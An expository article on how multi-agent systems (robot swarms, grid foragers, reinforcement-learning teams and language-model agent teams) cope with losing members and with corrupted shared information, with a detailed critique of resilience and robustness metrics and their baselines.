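# Robustness of collective multi-agent systems to agent loss and corrupted shared information

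## Agents, private memory and shared information

A collective multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that work on a common task, usually with no central controller. People build such groups because many machines can cover more ground than one, and because a group should survive the loss of a member. Researchers test robustness by studying what happens when members stop working mid-task or when the information they pass to one another becomes wrong.

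An *agent* is a program or robot in a multi-agent system that perceives, decides and acts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write an agent's decision as a function, *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *a* is the action, *o* is what the agent observes at that moment, *m* is what it retrieves from memory, and *Q* is the task. They wrote the formula for agents built on language models, but it applies equally well to a wheeled robot. The observation *o* can include messages from other agents and the current contents of a workspace it shares with them. A teammate's mistake can therefore affect a decision immediately through *o*, and can affect later decisions through *m* if the agent stores it.

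### Four kinds of group

The simplest groups exist only in simulation. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) places agents on a square grid, where they look for food, avoid hazardous cells and spend energy on every step. Each agent perceives only its own neighbourhood. An experimenter can easily delete two agents at a chosen step, or scramble half the marks the agents have left on the grid, and repeat the run as many times as the statistical analysis requires. But Khushiyant acknowledges that movement on a grid may not resemble the movement of physical robots through continuous space.

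Robot swarms are groups of fairly simple physical robots that act on local sensing and communication. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield worked with ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots, which had to travel as one cluster to an infrared beacon. Each robot's beacon sensor gives only two readings, lit or unlit, so no robot can work out alone where the beacon is. The cluster still finds it because robots with a clear line of sight to the beacon keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in shadow do, which pushes the whole cluster towards the light. This effect needs at least five working robots.

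Instead of writing the rules of cooperation by hand, engineers can train several agents together with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour through trial and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) describes drones that learned to collect data together and then lost members partway through a flight. Learned behaviour tends to break down in situations that training never covered, so the researchers varied the team size between training episodes to prepare the drones for working with one fewer member.

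The newest kind of group consists of language models that can run commands, edit files and send messages. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on one codebase, without active human intervention, to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux 6.9 kernel. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Many experiments on language-model teams used smaller or older models, so their results are hard to interpret without the model's name and a date.

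### Private memory and three ways of sharing

Suppose six robots are searching an office block for people after a fire. Each keeps its own record of the rooms it has entered and what it found there. That record is its *private memory*, the information an agent has stored from its own experience and that other agents cannot directly read or write. Each of Khushiyant's foragers has a private memory of up to fifty entries about food, danger, other agents and explored ground. Each entry holds a place, a time and a strength that fades.

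A language-model agent can have private memory too. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in agent teams that serve several users, gives each agent a store that only that agent can read and write. The agent decides what to keep from its documents and its exchanges with others. Only the latest message from another agent stays in its prompt, the text the model receives as input, so older messages survive only as the agent's own summary.

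*Shared information* is anything one agent writes and others use, and it travels by three channels.

Messages, such as the radio calls in the office block, go to particular recipients at a particular moment, and the routing determines who receives them. Gupta and colleagues compared a design in which every message passes through a fixed coordinator with one in which each agent forwards the conversation to whichever teammate it judges most useful. In the second, decentralised design, each agent sees only the messages it sent or received.

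Traces are marks that agents leave in the environment for others to read, such as an ant's pheromone trail or a chalk cross that a robot draws on the door of a searched room. Coordination through traces is called *stigmergy*, a term the French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 to describe how termites build. The result of one insect's work prompts the next piece of work, by the same insect or another. The agent that leaves a trace never needs to meet the one that reads it, and the chalk cross still works if the robot that drew it has since failed. Software agents can leave traces too. According to Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare*, which relays details from Anthropic's post, each agent on the compiler project had its own copy of the code and claimed a task through a lock file, a file whose presence means that another agent has taken the task.

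A common store is a single place that every agent can read and write, such as a floor plan on a server where all six robots colour in the rooms they have finished. Early teams of language models mostly had no common store. Hu and colleagues report that these teams combined separate memories with messages, and that their members duplicated work and spent much of their effort on communication. Shared documents and databases reduced these problems, but they became cluttered, agents writing at the same time clashed, and there was no control over who could write what. Many designs now combine private and shared memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes hybrid systems in which a policy decides whether each new item goes to the private layer or the shared one. One of these systems checks whether the item is useful to everyone or specific to one user.

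### How members fail

Failures differ in how much the failed member can still affect the rest of the group. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) lists six faults that can occur in a wirelessly connected robot swarm: in a robot's motors, communications, collision-avoidance sensors, beacon sensor or control system, or in all of these at once. The last is *agent loss*, in which the member stops working entirely. The others are *partial failures*, in which the member loses some abilities but stays in the group and keeps affecting it.

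When the fourth robot in the search team stops calling and no new crosses appear on the doors of its floor, the other robots cannot tell at once whether it has died or rolled behind a thick wall. If it has died, they must search again every room that it searched but did not report.

Teammates may not notice a partial failure. If the robot's wheels jam but its radio still works, it keeps announcing that it is on the third floor, the others keep leaving that floor to it, and nobody searches there. If the radio fails but the wheels still turn, the robot may do good work that its teammates then repeat, because to them it seems to have failed completely. Winfield and Nembrini similarly conclude that, in their swarm, a robot without communications drifts away and becomes another moving obstacle for the others to avoid.

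*Random error* is a wrong result, without pattern or purpose, from a member that otherwise works normally. For example, one robot's heat camera misses a person under a desk, and the robot marks the room as clear. Its teammates can't tell that mark from a correct one. A team that can estimate how often such errors occur can plan for them. In *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of multi-robot systems, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) separate disturbances that the robots have a statistical model of from those outside any model they have, and consider the second group much harder to handle.

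The most severe case is the *Byzantine agent*, a member that may send anything at all, including different falsehoods to different members. The name comes from a puzzle in which Byzantine generals must agree on a plan of attack by messenger while some of them are traitors. In the office block, such a robot might work faultlessly for an hour, then chalk crosses on doors it never opened and tell one teammate that the east wing is finished and another that the west wing is. Each report is plausible on its own, so the teammates can detect the contradiction only by comparing what they received. Malice can cause this behaviour, but a damaged memory chip could have the same effect. Because the definition sets no limit on behaviour, it also covers every milder failure, including silence. A group can outvote only a limited share of Byzantine agents.

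The scale ranks what a group has to allow for, not the damage it actually suffers. Bjerknes and Winfield found that a completely dead e-puck is fairly harmless because the swarm steers around it as an obstacle. An e-puck with dead motors and a working infrared signal does more harm, because its neighbours still detect it as a member and stay close to it, which holds the swarm back. Yet *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), which simulated faults in groups of five to twenty robots, found that in open space a motor failure can cripple the affected robot and have little or no effect on the others. The e-pucks had to stay together to move at all. When robots depend on one another less than that, the group loses roughly the stranded robot's share of the work.

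Shared information can also be damaged when no member has failed. Water from the sprinklers washes the chalk off a door, or a software fault shifts every entry on the common floor plan by one room. *Corruption* is any change, accidental or deliberate, that makes shared information wrong, weaker or misleading. The source can be a Byzantine agent or something like the sprinkler water, and the searchers who read the result usually cannot tell which.

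### Robustness and resilience

A group is *robust* if its performance holds up under damage, and *resilient* if its performance recovers afterwards. The search team is robust if it has two robots on every floor, because it can lose one and still finish each floor. With one robot per floor, the team is resilient if it notices that the robot on the third floor has gone silent and sends another one up.

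Prorok and colleagues define a robust system as one that withstands disturbances without changing its structure, and a resilient system as one that transforms itself to keep functioning after shocks that nobody modelled. A system hardened in advance against five adversaries behaves the same whether it faces five or none, so it always carries the overhead of that protection. A system that adapts on the spot carries overhead only when trouble comes, but it must also detect the trouble. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) gives a physical example of an adaptive system, a mixed team of flying and ground robots that regroups after permanent failures and continues the mission with the remaining robots. If a ground robot fails, the others stay connected in one network, but if a flying robot fails, some of the ground robots that depended on it drop out and the rest continue.

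Few authors keep to these definitions. Winfield and Nembrini complained two decades ago that "robust" could mean that the individual robots are simple and reliable, that the swarm copes with difficult terrain, or, most often, that it tolerates the failure of some members. The word has since acquired another sense. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026), which uses combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, a team is robust if it still wins when conditions differ from those it trained in. Khushiyant measures "robustness" as a ratio of performance before and after a disturbance, then reports the results as "resilience" scores. The meaning of such a score depends on its baseline, which the author's choice of word does not reliably indicate.

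### What sharing protects and what it exposes

Prorok and colleagues observe that connecting robots and letting them share information creates vulnerabilities that a lone robot does not have. In the office block, sharing information creates both the benefit and the vulnerability.

If each robot independently has a one-in-ten chance of breaking down during the search, a fact stored by only one robot has the same chance of being lost. If all six robots store the fact, it is lost only when all six break down, which happens about once in a million searches. Redundancy protects facts better than it protects work, because one surviving copy is enough to preserve a fact, whereas the e-puck swarm needs five working robots to make any progress towards its beacon.

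If the heat camera misses a person in one occupied room out of twenty, the robot marks that room as clear, the others read the mark and skip the room, and the chance that the team leaves the person behind stays at one in twenty. A teammate that ignored the mark and searched the room again would cut that chance to one in four hundred, as long as the two robots' errors are independent. The gain would be much smaller if both robots had identical cameras with the same blind spot, and the same worry applies to teams made of copies of a single language model. The second search also takes time, which the mark was meant to save.

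A group needs shared records to survive the loss of a member, and it needs some members whose information did not come from those records to catch a false one. Keeping both is difficult because private memory does not automatically stay independent of the shared records. In Khushiyant's model, agents multiply the strength of their own memories by the strength of the group's traces at the same location. A false trace that several agents have reinforced can therefore strengthen a mistaken private memory, and an agent that later checks the trace against that memory will find that the two agree.

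## How resilience is measured against a baseline

A resilience score is a group's performance under damage divided by its performance at some baseline, so that 1 means no loss. Researchers use several baselines, which can give very different scores for the same run. Most measures for groups of agents belong to one of four families:

- The *before/after ratio*, *P*(after) / *P*(before), compares the group with itself before the damage.
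- The *ratio to a matched control*, *P*(damaged) / *P*(control), compares the group with an otherwise identical run without the damage, over the same period.
- The *area under the curve*, (1/*F*(0)) × ∫ *F*(*p*) d*p* with *p* running from 0 to 1, summarises the group's performance *F* over all error rates *p*, relative to its performance without errors.
- The *time to recover*, *t*(recovered) − *t*(fault), is the number of seconds or steps the group needs to get back to normal.

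### One run, three scores

Suppose twelve agents forage for food and collect 120 units in the first half of a run. Two then fail, and the remaining ten collect 80 units in the second half. Food becomes scarcer during the run, so an undamaged group of twelve would have collected only 100 units in that half.

The before/after ratio is 80/120, or 0.67. This overstates the damage, because part of the drop would have happened with all twelve agents at work. The ratio to the matched control is 80/100, or 0.80. The survivors collected 8 units each, compared with 8.33 per agent in the control, a ratio of 0.96. The 0.80 ratio is more useful to anyone who depends on the food, since a fifth of the harvest is missing, while the 0.96 ratio is more useful for judging whether the survivors worked less well than agents in an undamaged group.

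If every agent contributes equally and none helps or hinders another, a group that loses two of its twelve members should keep 10/12 of its output, or 0.83. This *proportional expectation* is a useful reference for any score measured after agent loss. Here the group kept 0.80, so it lost slightly more than the two missing agents' share. The score per working agent, 0.96, is the same comparison expressed as a ratio (0.80 divided by 0.83).

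A before/after ratio can also overstate resilience. Foragers that start with an empty map improve as their traces and memories build up, and that improvement can hide a real loss. Khushiyant's scores of 0.786 and 0.859 for the foraging simulation are before/after ratios, so they mix the effect of the damage with any other changes during the run.

A matched control removes that problem, but it needs a second run. In a simulation, the experimenter can restart the same world without the failures. With robots in a working warehouse, nobody can observe what the undamaged group would have done. Tests of software agents can usually repeat the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as single agents, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It ran the same tasks with and without injected faults, such as failed tool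 calls, then divided the accuracy with faults by the accuracy without them and capped the result at 1. Most models scored near the cap, so the measure hardly separated them. The cap also introduces a small bias, because a model unaffected by faults will score slightly above or below 1 by chance, and capping only the higher scores pulls its average below 1.

A ratio is also hard to interpret without knowing how large the damage was. A score of 0.80 is ordinary for a group of twelve that has lost two members but would be remarkable for one that has lost six. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021) therefore includes a bound on the damage in its definition of *group resilience*, which requires a group to keep at least a fixed fraction of its original performance whenever the environment changes by no more than a set distance *K*.

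### Failed robots that stay in the swarm

Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023), in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, turned the proportional expectation into a formula. They call a swarm robust to a fault if it loses a smaller share of its performance than of its members:

*R* = Δ*P* + Δ*N*

Here Δ*P* is the relative change in performance, which is negative for a loss, and Δ*N* is the share of members that failed. The swarm is robust if *R* is above 0. For the twelve foragers, measured against the matched control, *R* = −0.20 + 0.17 = −0.03, which is just below the threshold.

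Their formula for fault tolerance uses another baseline, a healthy swarm without the failed robots:

*FT* = Δ*P*(faulty) − Δ*P*(smaller)

Δ*P*(faulty) is the change in performance when *m* robots fail and stay in the arena, and Δ*P*(smaller) is the change when the experimenter removes those *m* robots before the run. If *FT* is above 0, the swarm does better with its broken robots than without them. If it is below 0, the broken robots hinder the others, as the e-pucks with dead motors did.

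Milner and colleagues tried both formulas on a simulated warehouse in which 25 robots had 500 seconds to fetch items in a requested order. The table gives the number of items delivered for each type of fault.

| Failed robots | Smaller healthy swarm | Always signal that they are in the delivery area | Cannot pick up items | Cannot communicate | Cannot deliver items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
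| 1 | 39 | 41 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 35 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 40 | 12 |

Inability to deliver was the fault that mattered. Two robots with this fault cut deliveries from 39 to 15 (*FT* = −0.51, *R* = −0.54), because the swarm could not deliver the next item on the list while a faulty robot held the current one. Robots that could not communicate did no visible harm. A swarm with three of them made 40 deliveries, four more than a healthy swarm of 22 robots.

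The two formulas give different verdicts when three robots falsely signal that they are in the delivery area. The swarm delivered 35 items, a loss of 10% for 12% of its members, so it counts as robust. It does not count as fault tolerant, because a healthy swarm of 22 delivered 36, one item more. Healthy swarms of 24, 23 and 22 robots delivered 39, 35 and 36 items, so chance alone seems to change the result by an item or more, and the table does not report the spread. Only the effects of robots that cannot deliver are large enough to trust without that information.

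The proportional expectation also assumes that each robot adds about the same amount, which isn't true of a crowded swarm. In the same warehouse, 100 healthy robots delivered 74 items and 150 delivered 69. On those figures, a swarm of 150 that lost 50 robots would have an *R* of about 0.41, and would look very robust only because it started with too many robots.

### Scoring the fall and the recovery

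Milner and colleagues point out that their formulas use only the final result and leave out how long a swarm takes to repair itself. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measure performance during and after a disturbance separately. They define robustness as a team's expected total reward while the disturbance lasts, and resilience as its expected total reward afterwards, starting from whatever state the disturbance left it in. Across 82,620 experiments, tuning a team for ordinary cooperation also improved both measures when disturbances were mild, but this link weakened as disturbances grew. Neither measure is divided by a baseline, so a team that is better at the task will tend to score higher on both.

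Engineers usually plot a system's performance over time as a curve. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes its typical shape, in which performance is level, falls after a shock, may stay low for a while and then rises again. The area between this curve and the level the system would otherwise have kept is the performance it lost. By this measure, losing half of a group's output for ten minutes is equal to losing a tenth of it for fifty minutes.

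Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, applied this idea to groups of agents. They took their formula from Bilal Ayyub's 2014 work on systems that face several kinds of hazard. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, notes that Ayyub's model also allowed for the ageing of the system. For one indicator of the group's welfare and one shock, the score is

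*J* = (*T* + *FP* × Δ*f* + *RP* × Δ*r*) / (*T* + Δ*f* + Δ*r*)

*T* is the time before the shock. Δ*f* is the time from the shock to the lowest point of performance, and Δ*r* is the time from there to the end of the recovery period. The failure profile *FP* is the area under the group's performance curve during Δ*f*, divided by the area under the reference curve from an undisturbed run over the same steps. The recovery profile *RP* is the same ratio for Δ*r*. An undisturbed run has *FP* = *RP* = 1, which makes *J* = 1.

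The formula counts the lead-in before the shock as perfect performance, so a longer lead-in raises the score. A group that averages 0.5 of its reference during a 20-step fall and 0.8 during a 40-step recovery scores (40 + 10 + 32)/100 = 0.82 after a 40-step lead-in. After a 10-step lead-in, the same response to the shock scores (10 + 10 + 32)/70 = 0.74. Two such scores are comparable only if the shock comes at the same time in both runs.

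When several shocks follow one another, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine the scores in pairs:

((*J*₁ + *J*₂) / 2) × (1 + *J*₂ − *J*₁)

The result is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The second factor is meant to credit groups that learn from one shock to the next, but oddly, a group that scores 0.6 on one shock and 0.8 on the next gets 0.84, more than a group that scores 0.8 on both. A group that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56.

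Finally, they combine the *K* indicators with a harmonic mean, *K* / (1/*J*₁ + … + 1/*J*ₖ), which a single poor value pulls down sharply. Three indicators at 1 and one at 0.25 average 0.81, but their harmonic mean is 0.57. A group therefore cannot make up for a collapse in one aspect of its welfare by doing well in the others.

### Apples, bots and a shared baseline

The 2024 experiments used a game in which agents harvest apples from trees. Apples grow back more readily when more are left, and a tree disappears for good once an agent takes its last apple. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does best if everyone holds back. The four indicators were apples per agent, trees per agent, equality of consumption, and hunger. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared agents trained by reinforcement learning with agents that ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model. Each curve is an average of five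 episodes.

In one set of nine scenarios, apples suddenly vanished from the trees one, two or three times. Each apple had a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of vanishing each time. Scores generally fell as the removals became larger and more frequent, and they fell more for the GPT-4 agents, which harvested fast and eventually lost all their trees. But at a removal probability of 0.3, the trained agents scored higher after three removals than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the credit the formula gives for improvement between shocks. The group may have adapted, but the pairwise formula can also produce this result when a group merely does badly on an early shock.

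In the other set, two bots that harvested without restraint temporarily joined the group. The GPT-4 agents scored higher than the trained agents in all three scenarios. After the bots left, the GPT-4 agents changed how they harvested, whereas the trained agents kept harvesting at the same rate. The score compares each kind of agent with its own undisturbed runs, so a higher score means a smaller departure from its normal behaviour, not necessarily more apples left on the trees.

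*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of humans with groups of GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication. The four conditions behaved differently even without shocks, so the researchers replaced separate references with a common baseline. For each indicator, they averaged the five episodes of each condition into one curve and took the median of that curve over time. The baseline is the median of these four medians.

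With a common baseline, the score reflects both a group's general performance and how well it withstands damage. Suppose group A keeps 50 apples when undisturbed and 40 after a shock, and group B keeps 20 and then 18. Against their own baselines, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.90. Against a common baseline of 35, A scores 1.14 and B scores 0.51. A common baseline is better for deciding which group to rely on in a crisis, while separate baselines are better for comparing how much a shock disturbs each group. The common baseline also depends on which groups are in the study, so adding a fifth condition could change every score.

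The formula in the December 2025 paper differs from the 2024 one. It defines each profile as the integral of the ratio of disturbed to baseline performance, without dividing by the length of the period. As printed, an undisturbed run with a fall period of 20 steps, a recovery period of 40 and a lead-in of 40 would have *FP* = 20 and *RP* = 40 and would score 20.4, but the same paper gives 1 as the score for a run that matches the baseline. Dividing each integral by the length of its period restores the score of 1 and, because the common baseline is constant, makes the result identical to the 2024 formula. The published scores are mostly below 1, so they were almost certainly calculated with this division. Anyone who reimplements the measure should use the 2024 formula.

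The 2025 experiments always included a greedy bot and, as before, varied the number and size of apple removals across nine scenarios. Humans scored higher than GPT-4 agents across these scenarios. Communication helped the humans a little and the GPT-4 agents considerably. Without it, the GPT-4 agents' scores dropped sharply as removals became more severe, but with it, their scores held up in several intermediate scenarios and fell steeply only when removals were both frequent and large. Most messages from both humans and GPT-4 agents passed on observations, and few proposed or settled a joint plan, so the GPT-4 agents probably benefited largely from sharing what each could see.

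Practice may partly explain the humans' steady scores, since they played the scenarios in order from mildest to harshest. The GPT-4 agents played in the same order and carried memories from one scenario to the next, but they still did worse as the shocks grew. A further series with only humans ran for 1,000 steps, four times as long, and the apples regrew more slowly. Groups that could talk always scored above 0.79. The researchers did not run this series with GPT-4 agents because those groups had always run out of apples before step 250.

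### Performance as the error rate rises

The measures so far score one particular shock, whereas *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a team of language models performs over the whole range from no errors to constant errors. Each agent answers a question alone, reads the answers of the teammates that have a link to it, revises its own answer over further rounds, and takes part in a majority vote. In every round, each agent has a probability *p* of giving a random answer. The paper calls this agent failure, but the agent sends its teammates something wrong rather than falling silent, and it may work normally again in the next round.

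If *F*(*p*) is the team's accuracy at error rate *p*, the resilience of the team is

*R* = (1/*F*(0)) × ∫ *F*(*p*) d*p*, with *p* from 0 to 1

Running a team at every possible error rate would take forever, so Zhou and colleagues test six and join the points with straight lines:

*R* ≈ [*F*(0) + 2*F*(0.2) + 2*F*(0.4) + 2*F*(0.6) + 2*F*(0.8) + *F*(1)] / (10 × *F*(0))

In a test with 30 randomly connected teams on a chess task, the teams still performed much better than a single agent when there were errors, and *R* generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them. In the main experiments, which used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, the number of agents mattered more consistently than the number of links. On hard mathematics problems, the best design scored 0.813 with ten agents and ten links and 0.849 with twenty agents and twenty links. The ten-agent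 team scored 0.806 with three times as many links.

Prompts also made a large difference. G-Designer, a rival method that improved only the pattern of links and kept a default prompt, scored 0.490 on the same problems with ten agents and ten links. Zhou and colleagues rewrote each agent's prompt using cases in which teammates had corrected or misled it, so that it would learn when to keep its own answer.

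More agents help here partly because the errors are random. Random answers scatter over many options and seldom agree, so a majority of working agents can easily outvote them. Errors that all point to the same wrong answer would do more damage, and *R* does not cover them.

Dividing by *F*(0) also creates a problem, because a team that performs equally badly at every error rate scores a perfect 1. For example, a team that guesses on questions with ten options gets 10% right at every error rate, so *R* = 1. A team whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and finally 0.10 as *p* rises in steps of 0.2 has an *R* of only 0.68, even though it is more accurate than the guessing team at every error rate except the last, where the two are equal. Even a team that answered every question correctly up to *p* = 0.8 could not score above 0.91, because it too would be guessing at *p* =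 1.

The integral also gives equal weight to all error rates, so half of its range covers teams whose agents fail more often than they work. An operator whose agents err in 5% of rounds would learn more from *F*(0.05) than from *R*. Zhou and colleagues plot accuracy and resilience side by side for some teams. When they optimised a team for accuracy rather than resilience, its resilience dropped slightly.

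### Time to recover

Operators of computer systems have long measured the mean time to recovery, the average time from a failure until the service is back. That works for a server, which is either up or down. A language-model agent can keep running and sending messages after its reasoning has gone astray, for instance because it is working from an outdated plan. Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapts the measure to such cases. The recovery time for one fault is the sum of three parts:

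Δ*T* = *T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(execute)

The recovery time Δ*T* for a fault consists of the time to notice that the reasoning has drifted, choose a remedy and carry it out. MTTR-A is the mean of Δ*T* over all faults, and Or recommends the median as well because a few slow recoveries can distort the mean.

Or tried the measure in 200 simulated runs of a small news-retrieval workflow. The program recorded a fault when the best article matched the query poorly, or occasionally at random, and then applied one of four remedies. The median recovery took 6.21 seconds. Retrying a tool took 4.46 seconds, making a new plan 5.94, returning to an earlier state 6.99 and waiting for human approval 12.22. The decision and execution delays were simulated, so the ranking mostly reflects the delays that Or chose. Or stopped timing when the remedy was complete and did not check whether the agents' answers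 improved.

Recovery time matters more when faults are frequent, so Or relates it to the mean time between faults, MTBF, in a normalised recovery ratio:

*NRR* = 1 − MTTR-A / MTBF

The average stable period lasted 6.73 seconds and the average recovery took 6.21 seconds, which gives a ratio of 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077. In Or's reading, this means about 8% of running time was spent on corrections. But Or's own formula for the share of time in working order, MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR-A), gives 0.52, so the workflow spent nearly half its time recovering. A ratio near 0 is a bad result because it means recovery takes almost as long as the stable period between faults.

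Recovery time also depends on the threshold for counting a system as recovered. If a group returns to 95% of its old output in ten minutes and stays there, its recovery time is ten minutes with a 95% threshold, but with a 100% threshold it never recovers. Strzoda and colleagues point out that all summary scores similarly depend on where the analyst places the boundaries between the stages of the curve. They trained classifiers on simulated wireless networks to place the boundaries automatically, then applied them to a simulated airport. For the best models, the error in the overall resilience figures was below 1% on the networks and between 1.65% and 9.56% on the airport. Automatic placement is at least consistent, but it was less accurate on a different kind of system.

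Two groups can also recover equally often but with very different amounts of effort, which a success rate doesn't measure. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods for controlling household robots on 400 simulated tasks. It measured *recovery cost*, the extra planning, movement and risk between a disruption and the return to acceptable work, relative to undisturbed runs at the same stage of the same type of task. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed 56.3% and 55.8% of their tasks, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8.

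### What a report of resilience should state

A paper that reports a resilience score should state at least the baseline, the period it covers, and whether the score is for the whole group or per working agent. Without the baseline, a reader cannot tell whether 0.80 means that the group lost a fifth of its earlier output or a fifth of what it would have produced if no agents had failed. The paper should also state how many agents failed and when.

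The spread over repeated runs matters as much as the mean. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used the cooperative resilience score to rank 500 runs of random behaviour and derived a reward for training agents from the ranking. In a test with four agents and 50 episodes per method, groups trained with a version of this reward scored 0.889 with a standard deviation of 0.395, and groups trained with the ordinary reward scored 0.814 with a standard deviation of 0.469. The difference was not statistically significant, although it would have looked like a clear improvement from the means alone.

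Absolute performance should be reported alongside the ratio. In that same test, the raw counts separated the methods far better than the score did. Groups with the new reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, against 25 of 50 for the others, and ate an average of 22.9 apples against 16.7. Elsewhere in the study, several versions of the reward produced high resilience scores because the agents left most of the apples alone and earned little. Those versions were rejected because reward was considered as well as resilience.

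An adequate report on the twelve foragers would include the failure of two agents at half-time and the 80 units the survivors then collected, against 100 in matched undamaged runs over the same period. It would give the ratio as 0.80 for the group and 0.96 per working agent, with the number of paired runs and the standard deviation of the ratio across them.

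## A foraging simulation that removes agents and corrupts their traces

Khushiyant's foraging simulation, published in December 2025, tested one kind of group against both agent loss and corrupted traces. When Khushiyant removed two of twelve agents partway through a run, the group kept 0.786 of its earlier performance. When Khushiyant corrupted half of the traces on the grid, the group kept 0.859. Khushiyant attributes the second result to private memory, which would have helped the agents validate the traces. If that is right, the simulation is direct evidence that private information protects a group against corrupted sharing. Readers can check this explanation because Khushiyant also ran groups without memory and groups without traces, and gives the rule by which a trace changes a memory.

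### The grid, the memories and the traces

The agents move one cell at a time, in any of eight directions. Food is spread evenly over 10 to 15% of the cells, and obstacles take up another 5 to 8%. An agent senses traces up to two cells away, a window of 25 cells including its own. In the main comparison, seven agents shared a 15 × 15 grid, about one agent for every 32 cells.

Each of the four categories of private memory, such as food or danger, fades at its own rate, and an agent deletes a memory once its strength falls below 0.2.

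Each trace also has a strength and a category. At every step the simulation multiplies the strength by a factor between 0.95 and 0.998, depending on the category, and removes the trace when its strength falls below 0.1. With a factor of 0.95, a trace of strength 1 halves in about 14 steps and disappears after 45. With a factor of 0.998 it would last more than a thousand steps, but a separate age limit of 40 to 100 steps removes it first. No trace outlasts 100 steps, so a group that damages its traces once and then lays good ones will have a clean grid again within that time.

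### What memory and traces each contribute

Khushiyant ran each version of the group 50 times and gave it a composite score:

score = 1 × share of the grid explored + 15 × food per agent + 5 × coordination events

| Version of the group | Food per agent | 15 × food | Composite score | Grid explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | 110.56 | 1,658 | 1,660 | 80.0% |
| Full memory and traces | 110.19 | 1,653 | 1,654 | 79.5% |
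| Memory, no traces | 104.19 | 1,563 | 1,564 | 78.2% |
| Random movement | 74.36 | 1,115 | 1,117 | 84.8% |
| No memory, no traces | 61.74 | 926 | 927 | 85.4% |
| Traces, no memory | 60.59 | 909 | 910 | 90.1% |

Performance in this table is almost entirely a measure of food per agent. For the full group, food contributes 15 × 110.19 = 1,653 of the 1,654 points, which leaves about one point for exploration and coordination together. Exploring every cell would add one point, the same as each agent finding another fifteenth of a unit of food. The groups without memory explored more of the grid, but this had no visible effect on their scores.

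Memory accounted for most of the difference in scores. Agents with memory but no traces scored 69% more than agents with neither. The group with limited memory did as well as the full one, and Khushiyant estimates that ten entries, about two kilobytes, are nearly enough for an agent on these grids.

Traces alone did not improve the score. The group with only traces scored 910, compared with 927 for the group with neither traces nor memory. Traces may have helped a little when combined with memory, since removing them lowered the score from 1,654 to 1,564, a loss of 5.5%. But scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 320 points in both groups. With 50 runs per group, the 90-point gap has a standard error of about 66 points, and a gap this large would occur in about one comparison in six if traces made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing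 traces runs from a 13% loss to a 2% gain.

Agents that moved at random beat both groups without memory, by 20% and 23%. Khushiyant attributes this to agents without memory misreading traces, for example by following an old food mark to a cell that no longer has any food. That could explain the result for the group that had only traces, but not for the group with neither memory nor traces, which did about as badly. More likely, the movement rule itself works poorly when an agent has no memories to feed into it.

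### How a trace changes a memory

When an agent holds a memory of a place where others have left traces, it multiplies the strength of that memory by a consensus factor *C*. The factor depends on *N*, the number of agents that left traces there, and for a single agent also on the trace's strength *T*:

*C* = min(2, 1 + 0.3 × (*N* − 1)) if *N* is 2 or more

*C* = 0.8 × *T* if *N* is 1

A social weight, which varies by agent and category, scales the effect. The table below uses a weight of 1 and an initial memory strength of 0.5.

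| Traces at the place | *C* | New strength of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| From five or more agents | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| From three agents | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| From two agents | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| From one agent, strength 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| From one agent, strength 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 (deleted) |

Oddly, the rule can weaken a memory that a teammate's trace confirms. Suppose an agent remembers food in a cell, and one teammate has independently found and marked the same food. The rule lowers the strength of the agent's memory from 0.5 to 0.36. A lone trace would need a strength above 1.25 to reinforce a memory. If the trace then loses half its strength, the memory drops to 0.18 and the agent forgets the food, although the food has not changed.

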